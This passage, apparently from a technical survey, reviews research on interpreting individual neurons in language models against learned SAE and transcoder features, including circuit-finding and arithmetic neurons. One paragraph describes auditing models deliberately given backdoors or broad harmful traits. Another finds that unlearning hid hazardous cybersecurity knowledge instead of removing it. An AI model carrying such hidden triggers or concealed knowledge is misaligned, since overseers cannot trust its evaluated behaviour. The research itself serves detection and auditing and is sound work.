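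### Answering three objections to neurons

Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to re-examine why many researchers had stopped studying individual neurons. They did the work as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic and published it in two posts on 23 November 2026. In Part 1, they respond to three objections: single neurons activate on unrelated inputs, representations seem to change from layer to layer, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons. They interpret each neuron by what it adds to the stream as well as by what activates it. They test these interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

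Their main illustration is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at the inputs would see computer security and the Bible, and might well call the neuron polysemantic. The neuron's output shows what the two prompts have in common. The description that Choi and colleagues' method produced from the neuron's activations doesn't mention John.

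The first finding is that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Examining what a neuron adds tests superposition more directly than listing the inputs that activate it. If a neuron shared its output vector between two unrelated features, it would add something of both whenever it was active with the same sign, and later layers would have to deal with the unwanted part. The finding suggests that such mixing is rare, at least among concepts that the J-lens can express in words.

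This claim is narrower than saying that each neuron has one meaning or one main job, as Tigges and colleagues argue for most neurons. A neuron might add one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative, so it would never add both at once. The result also depends on what counts as one concept. "John" is a single token, so a readout in tokens treats the tool and the evangelist as the same, although a model that answers questions about both has to distinguish them somewhere.

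The second finding is that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving outputs between layers, which is possible because every layer adds to the same stream. If a vector that promotes "John" at layer 28 has a similar effect when added at another layer, the two layers share at least that part of their code. Researchers could then compare neurons in different layers without first learning a translation between them. The finding is compatible with the trend from enrichment to depletion, because an early neuron can add a direction and a late neuron can subtract the same one. However, the match is only approximate and doesn't hold across all layers, and later layers can use a direction for different purposes even when its meaning stays the same.

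Third, Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, which confirms that facts are distributed. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, and the model recalled it by several paths that a person could follow. This fits Niu and colleagues' conclusion that no small group of neurons simply stores a fact, but it contradicts the further claim that distributed facts are unreadable.

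The strength of the third finding depends on how strictly "related" is defined. In a prompt about the capital of Ireland, many active neurons will relate to Ireland, cities or government, including some that don't affect the answer. Ablation helps exclude these, but knowing that a neuron is relevant to the topic doesn't explain how the paths combine to produce "Dublin".

### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

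If outputs are this readable, researchers should be able to choose useful neurons without training anything. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried this with open models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They treated each neuron as a steering vector that the model switches on in certain contexts. To choose neurons for a task, they used the passages that activate each neuron most, an automatic description of those passages, and the J-lens readout of the neuron's output vector. Either an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude or a simple similarity search then selected the neurons. The method therefore uses both weights and activations, but no labelled examples.

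To detect harmful text, a neuron's activation is used as a score. The chosen neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar texts, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A trained classifier can give weight to some units just to cancel noise in others, as in Haufe and colleagues' example, and it can adjust its threshold to the labels. Neurons that a researcher selects by their meaning have neither advantage, so they are most useful when there are no labelled examples yet.

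Adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream to steer the model's behaviour worked about as well as trained steering methods. Antverg and Belinkov's rankings showed a similar contrast between probing and changing a model's output. A good steering vector only has to push the model in the right direction, and later layers already learned to respond to the neuron's output vector during training.

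Shone and Dunlap then compared neurons before and after further training, using models that researchers had deliberately given a flaw. Some had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. Others had become broadly harmful after training on a narrow kind of bad example, or had picked up a trait from data that seemed unrelated to it. Comparing each neuron with its counterpart in the original model helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. The further training had mostly reused functions that neurons had from pretraining, so a description of the original neuron is informative about the altered one. The comparison needs access to the original model, and deliberately inserted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones.

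In the other case study, Shone and Dunlap examined published models that had undergone "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. The models scored lower on questions about the subject, but most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. In the methods whose effect extended to new questions, the mechanism resembled a backdoor triggered by hazardous topics. Testing only a model's answers could not distinguish hidden knowledge from forgotten knowledge, because both lower the score.

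## Do learned features describe the layer better than its neurons?

Shone and Dunlap wrote of "returning" to neurons because many interpretability researchers had stopped working with them. From 2023, much of the field worked instead with features that a separate model learns from the network's activations. Later studies tested learned features and neurons in the same way and found that the features' advantage was narrower than the original argument for them had suggested.

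### The superposition argument

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Superposition would explain such neurons. If most feature directions involve many neurons, a researcher who studies one neuron at a time sees only fragments of many features, and a list of the directions would describe the layer better.

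Even one dimension can hold two features. Let f₁ and f₂ be features that are zero or positive, and let the network store only h = f₁ − f₂. When only one feature is present, ReLU(h) gives f₁ and ReLU(−h) gives f₂. If each is present in 1% of texts, independently, ReLU(h) is wrong in only 1% of the texts that contain f₁. By contrast, if both features have variance v, the covariance of h with f₁ is v and the variance of h is 2v, so the best linear readout explains only v² / (v × 2v) = ½ of the variance of f₁, however rare the features are. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use a similar case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* to show that which features can be recovered depends on the decoder.

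A layer can have polysemantic neurons without using superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues give another example, in which a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and there are four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron is active in one context, the model is certain there and guesses among three tokens elsewhere, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is active in two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. For this reason, Bricken and colleagues failed to get monosemantic neurons by training models with very sparse activations,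 and they decided to look for the features after training instead.

### What a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder approximate

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) treats each activation vector as a sum of a few feature directions. If a is the vector of a layer's neuron activations, the SAE computes

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (a − b) + cᵢ)

â = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ.

The encoder vector eᵢ determines when feature i is active, the decoder vector dᵢ is its direction, and b and cᵢ are learned constants. Training minimises

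‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises activity, so only a few features are active at a time. Many later versions use TopK, which keeps the k strongest features instead of applying a penalty. Others use JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each feature and sets weaker activations to zero. Stronger methods for finding sparse sums exist, but Bricken and colleagues avoided them partly because they might recover features that the network can't access. An SAE's encoder, by contrast, is about as powerful as a feed-forward layer.

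A transcoder has nearly the same form but a different target. If x is the layer's input and y its output, the version that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed computes

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

ŷ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

and minimises ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ).

| Account | What it reads | What it rebuilds |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on neuron activations | The activations | The same activations |
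| SAE on the layer's output | The output | The same output |
| Transcoder | The layer's input | The layer's output |
| The layer's own neurons | The layer's input | The layer's output, exactly |

The neuron ReLU(a + b − 1) from the XOR example is active only when both "Michael" and "Jordan" are present. An SAE on the layer's output can learn a feature for Michael Jordan, but the feature's encoder reads the finished output, so it doesn't show how the layer computed that output. A transcoder has to produce the output from the two names, so its encoder should learn to read both.

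Transcoders also make it easier to connect layers. If we ignore attention and rescaling, an earlier feature i contributes zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ) to a later feature j at the same token. Only zᵢ depends on the text, while dᵢ · eⱼ is constant. For example, if dᵢ · eⱼ is 0.5 and zᵢ is 2, the contribution is 1. With an SAE there is no such constant, because the connection passes through all the neurons of the layer in between.

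In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 random transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features. They didn't include the layer's neurons in the comparison.

### Features and neurons in a small model

Bricken and colleagues had made that comparison in 2023, in a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activation vectors and mostly studied an SAE with 4,096 features.

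One feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Its direction had sizeable weights on 27 neurons. The neuron with the most similar activations responded to a mixture of non-English languages, with Arabic only a small part, so examining neurons one by one would not have revealed this feature. An SAE trained on a second transformer with a different random initialization learned a feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first.

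For a more general test, one of the researchers scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The examples came evenly from the whole range of activations, because many neurons look monosemantic only in their strongest activations. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. The team considered scores above 8 quite interpretable, and a score of 0 meant that the researcher couldn't form a hypothesis.

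Another test measured whether explanations of the units predict their effects on the output. A language model read an explanation written from a unit's activations alone, then had to distinguish tokens that the unit promotes from random ones. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. SAE training does not use these effects on the output, so the result is good evidence that the features are related to the model's computation. But the features did not capture everything the layer does, since replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction increased the loss by 21% as much as removing the layer did.

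These differences are large, but they come from a very small layer. One layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 28 times as many neurons, so its features may share neurons less. Current models also have gated neurons, which Bricken and colleagues' model lacked, and a gated neuron's positive and negative activations can mean different things.

### Neurons on a benchmark built for features

Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison in five larger or deeper models, from Pythia-70M to Gemma-2-9B, using SAEBench, a set of tests designed for SAEs. They scored the neurons as if they were SAE features, using either all of them or only the ten most active at each token. The table gives results for the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Higher scores are better except for absorption, where lower is better.

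| Measure | SAE | Transcoder | All neurons | Ten most active neurons | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Sparse probing | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Predicting activity from an explanation | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Leaving other attributes unchanged | 0.985 | 0.940 | 0.952 | 0.943 | – |
| Removing a spurious correlation | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |

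Neurons clearly outperform SAE features only on absorption, which measures how far a method splits a simple concept, such as "begins with S", over several features. For example, an SAE may have a general feature for S that fails to activate on "snake" because a separate snake feature activates instead. Neurons avoid this problem, but so does a random network, so the better score is only weak evidence of how much the neurons represent.

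Explanations of neurons score lower than explanations of SAE features when all neurons are included, but keeping only the ten most active neurons removes most of the gap. In Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 0.817 for the SAE, 0.751 for all neurons and 0.807 for the top ten. This suggests that short descriptions miss a neuron's weak activations. However, dropping those activations also discards much of the layer's output. In Gemma, the ten neurons alone accounted for only 16% of the output's variance, compared with 70% for the SAE.

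The scores for leaving other attributes unchanged come from edits to facts, such as changing Japan's capital without changing its continent. They look excellent for every method, but the edits changed the intended attribute only about 1% of the time or less, and an edit that changes almost nothing will also leave other attributes unchanged. SAEs did best at removing spurious correlations, such as a classifier's use of gender to predict profession, although Ye and colleagues found this measure highly unstable.

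They concluded that the two kinds of unit are about equally interpretable, since most differences were much smaller than the spread between seeds and settings. But a spread that large could hide a real difference, and the SAEs did slightly but consistently better on explanations. The phrase "nearly as interpretable" in their title is a fair summary.

One of the researchers also judged 50 units of each kind, without knowing their origin, from the ten texts that activated each unit most.

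| Unit | Surface pattern | Broader concept | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Neurons, only when among the ten most active | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| SAE features | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder features | 16 | 11 | 23 |

Transcoders had more features with some kind of pattern, mostly because more of them responded to a particular word or symbol. Broader concepts were about equally common in every group compared. These results are much less favourable to SAEs than those of Bricken and colleagues' blind test, probably in part because of the choice of examples. Ye and colleagues used only the strongest activations, a choice that also favoured neurons in Shabalin and Piotrowski's sort tests.

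### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Learned features and neurons can score equally well because they are the same units or because they are different but equally clear ones. Ye and colleagues compared the decoder vectors of a transcoder for Gemma-2-2B with the neurons' output vectors. Of the transcoder's 16,384 features, 66% had a cosine similarity below 0.3 with every neuron, and only 3.2% had a similarity above 0.9 with any neuron. Ye and colleagues judged 28% of the unmatched features to represent a broader concept. They could not tell whether the transcoder had separated the neurons' mixed meanings into simpler parts or produced features that the layer doesn't have.

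In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski published a paper with a seemingly opposite conclusion, subtitled *Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise*. They examined 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They counted a feature as neuron-like if its encoder and decoder both had a similarity above 0.7 with the same neuron, treating the neuron's positive and negative sides as two units. The table covers six of the models and gives averages for the first and second halves of their layers.

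| Model | Share of features, later half | Share of feature activations, earlier half | Share of feature activations, later half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 9.4% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.2% | 10% | 25% |

Neuron-like features are a minority of every dictionary, but in 7 of the 13 transcoders they accounted for more than half of all activations in the later half of the model's layers. With a looser threshold of 0.6, at a layer two thirds of the way through the model, they accounted for more than half of activations in most of the transcoders, and for 83% in Gemma 3 27B.

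The two studies disagree mostly because they count different things. Ye and colleagues counted each feature once, while a share of activations gives more weight to frequently active features. If 7% of features are active 15 times as often as the others, they produce 0.07 × 15 = 1.05 activations for every 0.93 from the rest, or 53% of the total. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neuron-like features were more than ten times as active as the others on average. A random dictionary entry is therefore probably unlike any neuron, but a random active feature in a late layer often copies one.

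Other choices by Ye and colleagues widened the gap. They studied a layer in the middle of the model, where neuron-like features are only starting to become common. They also searched for the highest similarity rather than the highest absolute similarity. A feature that copies a gated neuron's negative side has a decoder pointing away from the neuron's output vector, so their search would have missed it.

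In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, neuron-like transcoder features were typically active about a third as often as their neurons, on a subset of the same texts. The transcoder has in effect cut off the neurons' weaker activations.

### Which features belong to the layer?

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders that differed only in their random initialization to test whether the other features reflect the layer or only the transcoder. They counted a feature as recurring if the second transcoder had one with a similar encoder and decoder.

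| Size of the dictionary | Neuron-like features | Features that recurred | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 8,100 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 14,200 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 11,500 | 22,000 | 10,500 |

Over 90% of the neuron-like features recurred in the smallest and largest dictionaries. Of the other features, about 9% recurred in the smallest and 1% in the largest. A dictionary 32 times as large added only about 12,000 stable features, bringing the total close to 20,480, which is the number of neurons in the layer if each is counted once per sign.

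The paper's abstract goes further and states that only neuron-like features correspond stably to something in the layer. The paper's results don't fully support this. In the largest TopK dictionary, about half of the recurring features were not neuron-like. In a JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features, 67,000 recurred and only 13,000 were neuron-like, so at least 54,000 of the recurring features were not. Shabalin and Piotrowski report these features but have no explanation for them.

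Their other main test compares the transcoder's input-to-output Jacobian with the layer's. Suppose "Michael" always comes with "Jordan" in the training texts. A transcoder feature that responds only to "Michael" would produce the right output every time. Its Jacobian would still be wrong, because the layer also responds to changes in "Jordan".

In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the layer's. The neuron-like features alone also reached about 0.3, and all the others together reached about 0.05. The same number of real neurons had a higher similarity than the whole transcoder. This is the strongest evidence that the other features don't follow the layer's computation, though a Jacobian describes only the effects of small changes to the input. A feature could be inaccurate for small changes and still correctly predict the effect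 of removing a whole concept.

Experiments on addition complicate the comparison. In a transcoder for Llama-3.1-8B, 87 features wrote to the directions that carry sums, which Feucht and colleagues had traced to 28 neurons. Of these features, 63 closely matched a neuron and 24 matched less well. Removing the 63 lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 75.2%, while removing the 24 had no noticeable effect, so Shabalin and Piotrowski consider the 24 artefacts of training. But removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6%, so the 24 apparently contribute to addition when the other 63 are missing.

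Part of the problem may be that the training objective only loosely constrains which features are learned. In the TopK transcoders, features that weren't neuron-like stayed fairly close to their random starting directions, with a median similarity of 0.48. When the researchers started the encoders at neuron directions instead, 92% of features ended with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to a neuron, compared with 11% from random starts, with little loss in reconstruction quality. Very different dictionaries can therefore fit the same layer about equally well.

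### Replacing the layer with neurons or a linear map

If neurons are good units, a few of them should be enough to approximate the layer's output. Keeping only the most active ones doesn't work. In Gemma 3 4B, the result was further from the real output than the average output would have been. The pruned neurons beat transcoders on KL divergence only after Shabalin and Piotrowski added their trained linear map, and the same pattern held in other models. Transcoders still explained more variance in Gemma 3 4B, so some of what they reconstruct seems to make little difference to the model's predictions.

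The comparison favours neurons in one respect, because the linear map was trained partly on the KL divergence itself, while the transcoders were used as published, without that correction. A fair test would give both the same final round of training. The result still shows that the most active neurons contain most of what later layers need, since a linear map of their summed output can't restore information that the pruning removed.

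Adding a second linear map, straight from the layer's input, improved the variance explained but not the KL divergence. Some of the output is thus a linear function of the input that needs neither neurons nor features to describe it. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, took this idea to its limit and replaced whole feed-forward layers with a single linear map,

ŷ = Wx + b.

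The best linear map, with W and b solved for exactly, explains 95% of the variance in a GPT-2 layer, while a map fitted by ordinary training explained only about 25%. A poorly trained map can therefore make a layer look far more nonlinear than it is.

Across the 36 layers of three small models, the variance explained ranged from about 20% to 99.6%, with sharp jumps between neighbouring layers. The pattern was nearly the same on encyclopaedia articles, a novel and mathematical puzzles. GPT-2 and Pythia-160M have the same width, depth and nonlinearity but very different patterns, so training must determine how linear a layer becomes. The table shows how the replacement changes perplexity, which was 64 for the original GPT-2 and 41 for the original Llama-160M on these texts.

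| Layer | Variance explained | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, first | 79% | 2.6 |
| GPT-2, second | 95% | 1.1 |
| Pythia-160M, second | 45% | 63 |
| Llama-160M, first | 96% | 76 |
| Llama-160M, eleventh | 56% | 8.8 |

In Llama-160M's first layer, the linear map misses only 4% of the variance, but replacing the layer with it ruins the model. The percentage explained can also be high because of a single direction with enormous values. Such a direction accounts for almost all of the 99.6% explained in GPT-2's third layer, where the map explains only 16% of the variance in the typical output coordinate.

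A linear map has no units to interpret, so it doesn't compete with neurons or features as an explanation, but it is a useful baseline. Explaining 70% of a layer's variance with a transcoder is a weak result if a linear map explains 79%. It is unclear how often this matters in large models. In two layers of TinyLlama-1.1B, the linear map explained only 4 to 7% of the variance.

### Interpretable features in random networks

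In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model explained 100 features from each SAE, then judged whether marked tokens fitted each explanation. In the largest model, the scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and random networks. Scores fell to about chance only in a control where every occurrence of a token got a new random vector.

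The control suggests why. Words keep consistent vectors in a random network, and most words are rare, so the activations are already sums of a few items from a long list, which an SAE can recover. A feature that responds only to the word "span" is easy to explain and predict, whether or not the network has learned anything.

The features of trained and random models did differ. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activations were spread over different tokens. A feature active on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features are more abstract. In random models, it stayed low. Bricken and colleagues had seen the same contrast in their one-layer model, where shuffling the weights left mainly single-token features and features they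 could not interpret.

The result therefore shows that a high average explanation score isn't enough to conclude that an SAE has found what the network learned. It doesn't show that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones, a reading Heap and colleagues explicitly reject. Their SAEs also take the residual stream as input, so the study doesn't directly test features for feed-forward layers. Neurons have the same problem. In Ye and colleagues' explanation test, neurons scored 0.710 in trained Gemma and 0.679 in a random network. A random network also nearly matched trained neurons in sparse probing.

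### Where learned features do better

Learned features have the clearest advantage on narrow concepts, such as two-word phrases. Most of the chosen transcoder features for Gemma 3 4B responded most strongly to such phrases, but none of the chosen neurons did. A layer with 10,240 neurons has too few for every common phrase to have its own, while a dictionary of 262,000 features has room for many of them. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure that the layer itself treats each phrase as a unit.

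Early layers are also harder to describe with neurons. In all nine transcoders checked, at most a third of the important features in early layers were neuron-like, and the share usually fell further when the researchers kept only the most influential features. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' evidence that early neurons combine to detect phrases, but it might also mean that transcoders are worse at copying early neurons.

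Most of the favourable results for neurons come from their strongest activations or from keeping a few dozen neurons at each token, so weaker activations are less well covered. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", no layer-22 neuron represents red alone. Three polysemantic neurons are active together, and transcoder features that combine two to four neurons pick out the colour cleanly. On texts where such a feature is active, its neurons' activations form a cluster separate from the activations in their unrelated uses. The neurons' joint activations therefore contain the information, but a list of single neurons would miss it.

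These advantages depend on having many more features than neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against transcoders less than four times as wide as the layer. Training one that wide takes a lot of compute for mixture-of-experts models, which divide a layer into many specialised sub-layers and use only a few for each token. One layer of Qwen3.5-35B has 131,584 neurons, and the transcoder Shabalin and Piotrowski trained for it had a matching feature for only about a quarter of them.

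## Can small sets of neurons reproduce a model's behaviour?

A circuit only has to account for one behaviour, whereas a transcoder has to cover everything a layer does. Most researchers who traced detailed circuits still built them from learned features, because circuits made of neurons seemed to need far too many. Arora and colleagues found that the difference in size came mostly from which values researchers had counted as neurons and how they had scored them.

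### The agreement task

The study used Llama 3.1 8B and a standard benchmark for subject-verb agreement. Each example is a pair of sentence beginnings that differ in whether the verb's subject is singular or plural, and the examples follow four templates.

| Sentence | Verb | Changed sentence | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | The parent | is |
| The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
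| The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
| The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

The behaviour to explain is the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the incorrect one. For each template, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs to choose a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it. Each node in a circuit is one neuron at one token position, so a neuron that matters at both "secretaries" and "cars" counts as two nodes.

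To build a circuit of k nodes, they scored every node and kept the k highest. They then set the other nodes to their average activations and measured faithfulness (how much of the behaviour the circuit preserves) and completeness (how much of it remains without the circuit).

Their first change was to use the activations inside the feed-forward layer instead of the coordinates of its output, which made circuits about 100 times smaller. They attribute the difference to the privileged basis. A neuron usually affects nearly all of the output's 4,096 coordinates, so preserving its effect may require keeping many coordinates but only one activation.

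### Integrated gradients

Even a five-word sentence has more than 2 million nodes in this model, too many to ablate one by one. Gradients can estimate the effect of every node at once. If m is the measure of the behaviour and v is a node's activation, the gradient ∂m/∂v is the change in m per unit of change in v. The simplest estimate multiplies this gradient by the difference in v between the two sentences.

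That estimate fails when a neuron's effect levels off. Suppose v is 0 for the singular subject and 4 for the plural one, and m equals v until v reaches 1, then stays at 1. Changing v from 0 to 4 raises m by 1, but the gradient at v = 4 is 0, so the estimate is 0 too.

Integrated gradients, the usual method in circuit tracing, instead averages the gradient at n points between the two values:

IG(v) = Δv × (1/n) × Σ ∂m/∂v, calculated at v′ + (i/n)Δv for i = 1, …, n,

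where v′ is the activation for the changed sentence and Δv is the difference. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first quarter of the path and 0 afterwards. The exact average is ¼, which gives the correct effect, 4 × ¼ = 1. With ten points, only the first two (0.4 and 0.8) have a gradient of 1, so the estimate is 0.8. More points would reduce this error, but each one requires another backward pass through the model, and the gradients of deep models are noisy.

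With this method, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features.

### RelP

The second change was to replace integrated gradients with RelP (relevance patching), which needs only one backward pass. Its score is

RelP(v) = Δv × ∂m/∂v, with the gradient taken in a replacement model.

The replacement model produces exactly the same output as the original, but it treats three quantities as constants when computing gradients:

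- the number by which each normalisation step divides the stream
- the weights that determine how much each attention head takes from each position
- the factor σ(z) in Swish(z) = z × σ(z), so that Swish becomes multiplication by a fixed number.

The product of the two readings in a gated neuron is still nonlinear, so RelP halves the gradient. The toy neuron from the first section shows why. For the input (1, 2, −1), its gate reading is 2, its linear reading is 1.5 and σ(2) is about 0.88, so its activation is 0.88 × 2 × 1.5 ≈ 2.64. The table gives each input entry multiplied by its gradient, with σ(2) held constant.

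| Input entry | Without halving | With halving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.66 |
| −1 | 1.76 | 0.88 |
| Sum | 5.28 | 2.64 |

Halving keeps the total contribution constant from layer to layer. Without it, the contributions would add up to twice the activation, because the gradient method counts the full product once for each of its two factors. The total would double again at every gated layer, so a path through five of them would count for 32 times its correct value.

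Because RelP treats some quantities as constants, its score for a neuron leaves out any effect the neuron has by changing which position an attention head attends to. Arora and colleagues tested every circuit on the original model, so an inaccurate score can lead to a poor circuit, but the test would still show that the circuit is poor.

### About 200 nodes

With RelP, circuits of about 200 nodes had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four templates. They were about as small as circuits built from SAE features, even though the SAE circuits could include the SAE's reconstruction error as a node. Neuron circuits also did well when the researchers chose them without the changed sentences, using v in place of Δv.

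RelP's advantage may be smaller for other kinds of circuit. On a benchmark for finding circuits made of whole attention heads and feed-forward layers, RelP and an older method that uses an ordinary gradient both averaged 0.08. A perfect score is 0, and random choices get 0.74.

The neurons' roles also fit their positions in the sentence. In a 500-node circuit for sentences like the one about secretaries, the important nodes at the subject and the preposition were mostly in middle layers and tracked whether the noun was singular or plural. One of these neurons responds to plural nouns in several languages. At "cars", the last word before the verb, the important nodes were mostly in late layers and related to the verb's form.

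The circuits are much less compact when one counts connections. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness.

### From Dallas to Austin

To study a task with an intermediate step, they asked the chat version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model presumably has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had traced how another model does such a task, using cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several layers.

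For the Dallas question, 257 neurons each contributed more than 0.5% of the total score being explained. The researchers picked 23 whose automatic descriptions were particularly meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These groups matched the categories from the transcoder study.

Each group was steered by multiplying its neurons' activations by a number α between −4 and 4, where 0 ablates the neurons and a negative value reverses their effect. Steering changed the top answer for every group except "state". When the "Texas" group was suppressed, the model still named state capitals, but of other states. This is good evidence that these neurons carry the intermediate step, because a model that had lost the whole task would not have kept naming state capitals.

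One neuron in the "say a capital" group had a similar role in all the questions. Changing its activation alone could make the model answer with the state instead of the capital in most examples, as one would expect if the model had identified the state, such as Texas, but not gone on to find its capital.

The steering results are weaker evidence for the diagram as a whole. The researchers chose one value of α for each group, and selected the 23 neurons partly because their descriptions fitted the task. The other 234 neurons also passed the threshold, but the diagram doesn't explain what they do.

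Automatic descriptions can also fail to reveal a neuron's role. On 10,000 addition problems, one neuron's attribution score almost perfectly identified sums ending in 1 (AUC 0.999), but its description is about the word "and" before lists. The same search found neurons for each of the ten final digits. As a check, the researchers looked for neurons that tracked the remainder after division by each number from 2 to 9. They found clear cases only for 2 and 5, which divide 10, and one other number, whose result the neuron for 2 explains.

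### Neurons that add

Feucht and colleagues studied addition in the base version of the same model with a different method, and included questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They first looked for the directions in the residual stream that carry each quantity, using distributed alignment search. This method learns a small set of directions R such that copying only the part of the stream along R from one prompt to another changes the answer as predicted:

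new h = h + R(Rᵀh′ − Rᵀh),

where h comes from the prompt being changed and h′ from the other prompt. For example, if R carries the starting month, copying from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should give December.

Just before the feed-forward block in layer 18, they could swap the starting month, weekday or hour this way with over 95% success. Just after the block, success for months fell by about 80 percentage points, while swaps using directions that carry the answer began to work. The block therefore seems to combine the two inputs.

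The model had not yet worked out the month, however. When the researchers copied the answer directions from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, the month that corresponds to 14. Copying the other way, from "six months after August" into an addition problem, raised the probability of 14. It also raised the probability of 114, perhaps because the copied state doesn't specify the hundreds. The model can also add correctly but fail to convert the sum into a month. It often got "twenty months after October" wrong, for example, but when it answered months questions like this one wrongly, the copied state still gave the correct sum in 63% of cases.

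To find the neurons responsible, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each output vector o lies along the answer directions:

ω = ‖Rᵀo‖ / ‖o‖.

Keeping only neurons with ω above 0.4 gave 28 for addition, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. A random vector would score only about √(16/4,096) ≈ 0.06 for the 16 directions used for addition. The 28 addition neurons are the ones whose ablation sharply reduced accuracy on addition, and they include every neuron kept for the other tasks except one hours neuron.

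The 28 neurons form groups that respond periodically to the sum. A sum n is at an angle of 360° × n / T on a circle with period T. For 18 + 4 = 22, the angle is 72° on the circle with period 10, 144° with period 5 and 0° with period 2. The neurons in each group write to the same circle, and their scaled output vectors add up to an arrow pointing at the sum's angle.

A circle with period 100 could distinguish all sums below 100 by itself, but neighbouring numbers would be only 3.6° apart, compared with 180° on a circle with period 2. Ablating the two neurons with period 2 moved probability from the correct answer to its neighbours, as one would expect if these neurons separate odd sums from even ones.

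Gated neurons are well suited to this computation because they can multiply a reading of one input by a reading of the other. Finding the position of a sum requires such products, since cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. On the questions about time, about 17 of the 28 neurons read one input with their gate weights and the other with their linear weights.

The 28 neurons are probably not the whole mechanism, even within layer 18. When Feucht and colleagues ablated all the other neurons in the layer, most of the new errors were in sums of two large numbers, so the list may be missing neurons with longer periods. Feucht and colleagues also didn't trace how later layers turn 14 into February.

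Other formats seem to use many of the same neurons. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared equations, word problems and Python code in three Llama 3 models and found a small set of neurons that all three formats share. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. The copied activations may contain the answer itself, so this is better evidence that the formats represent answers in the same way than that they share every step of the calculation.

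### Groups of neurons without a chosen task

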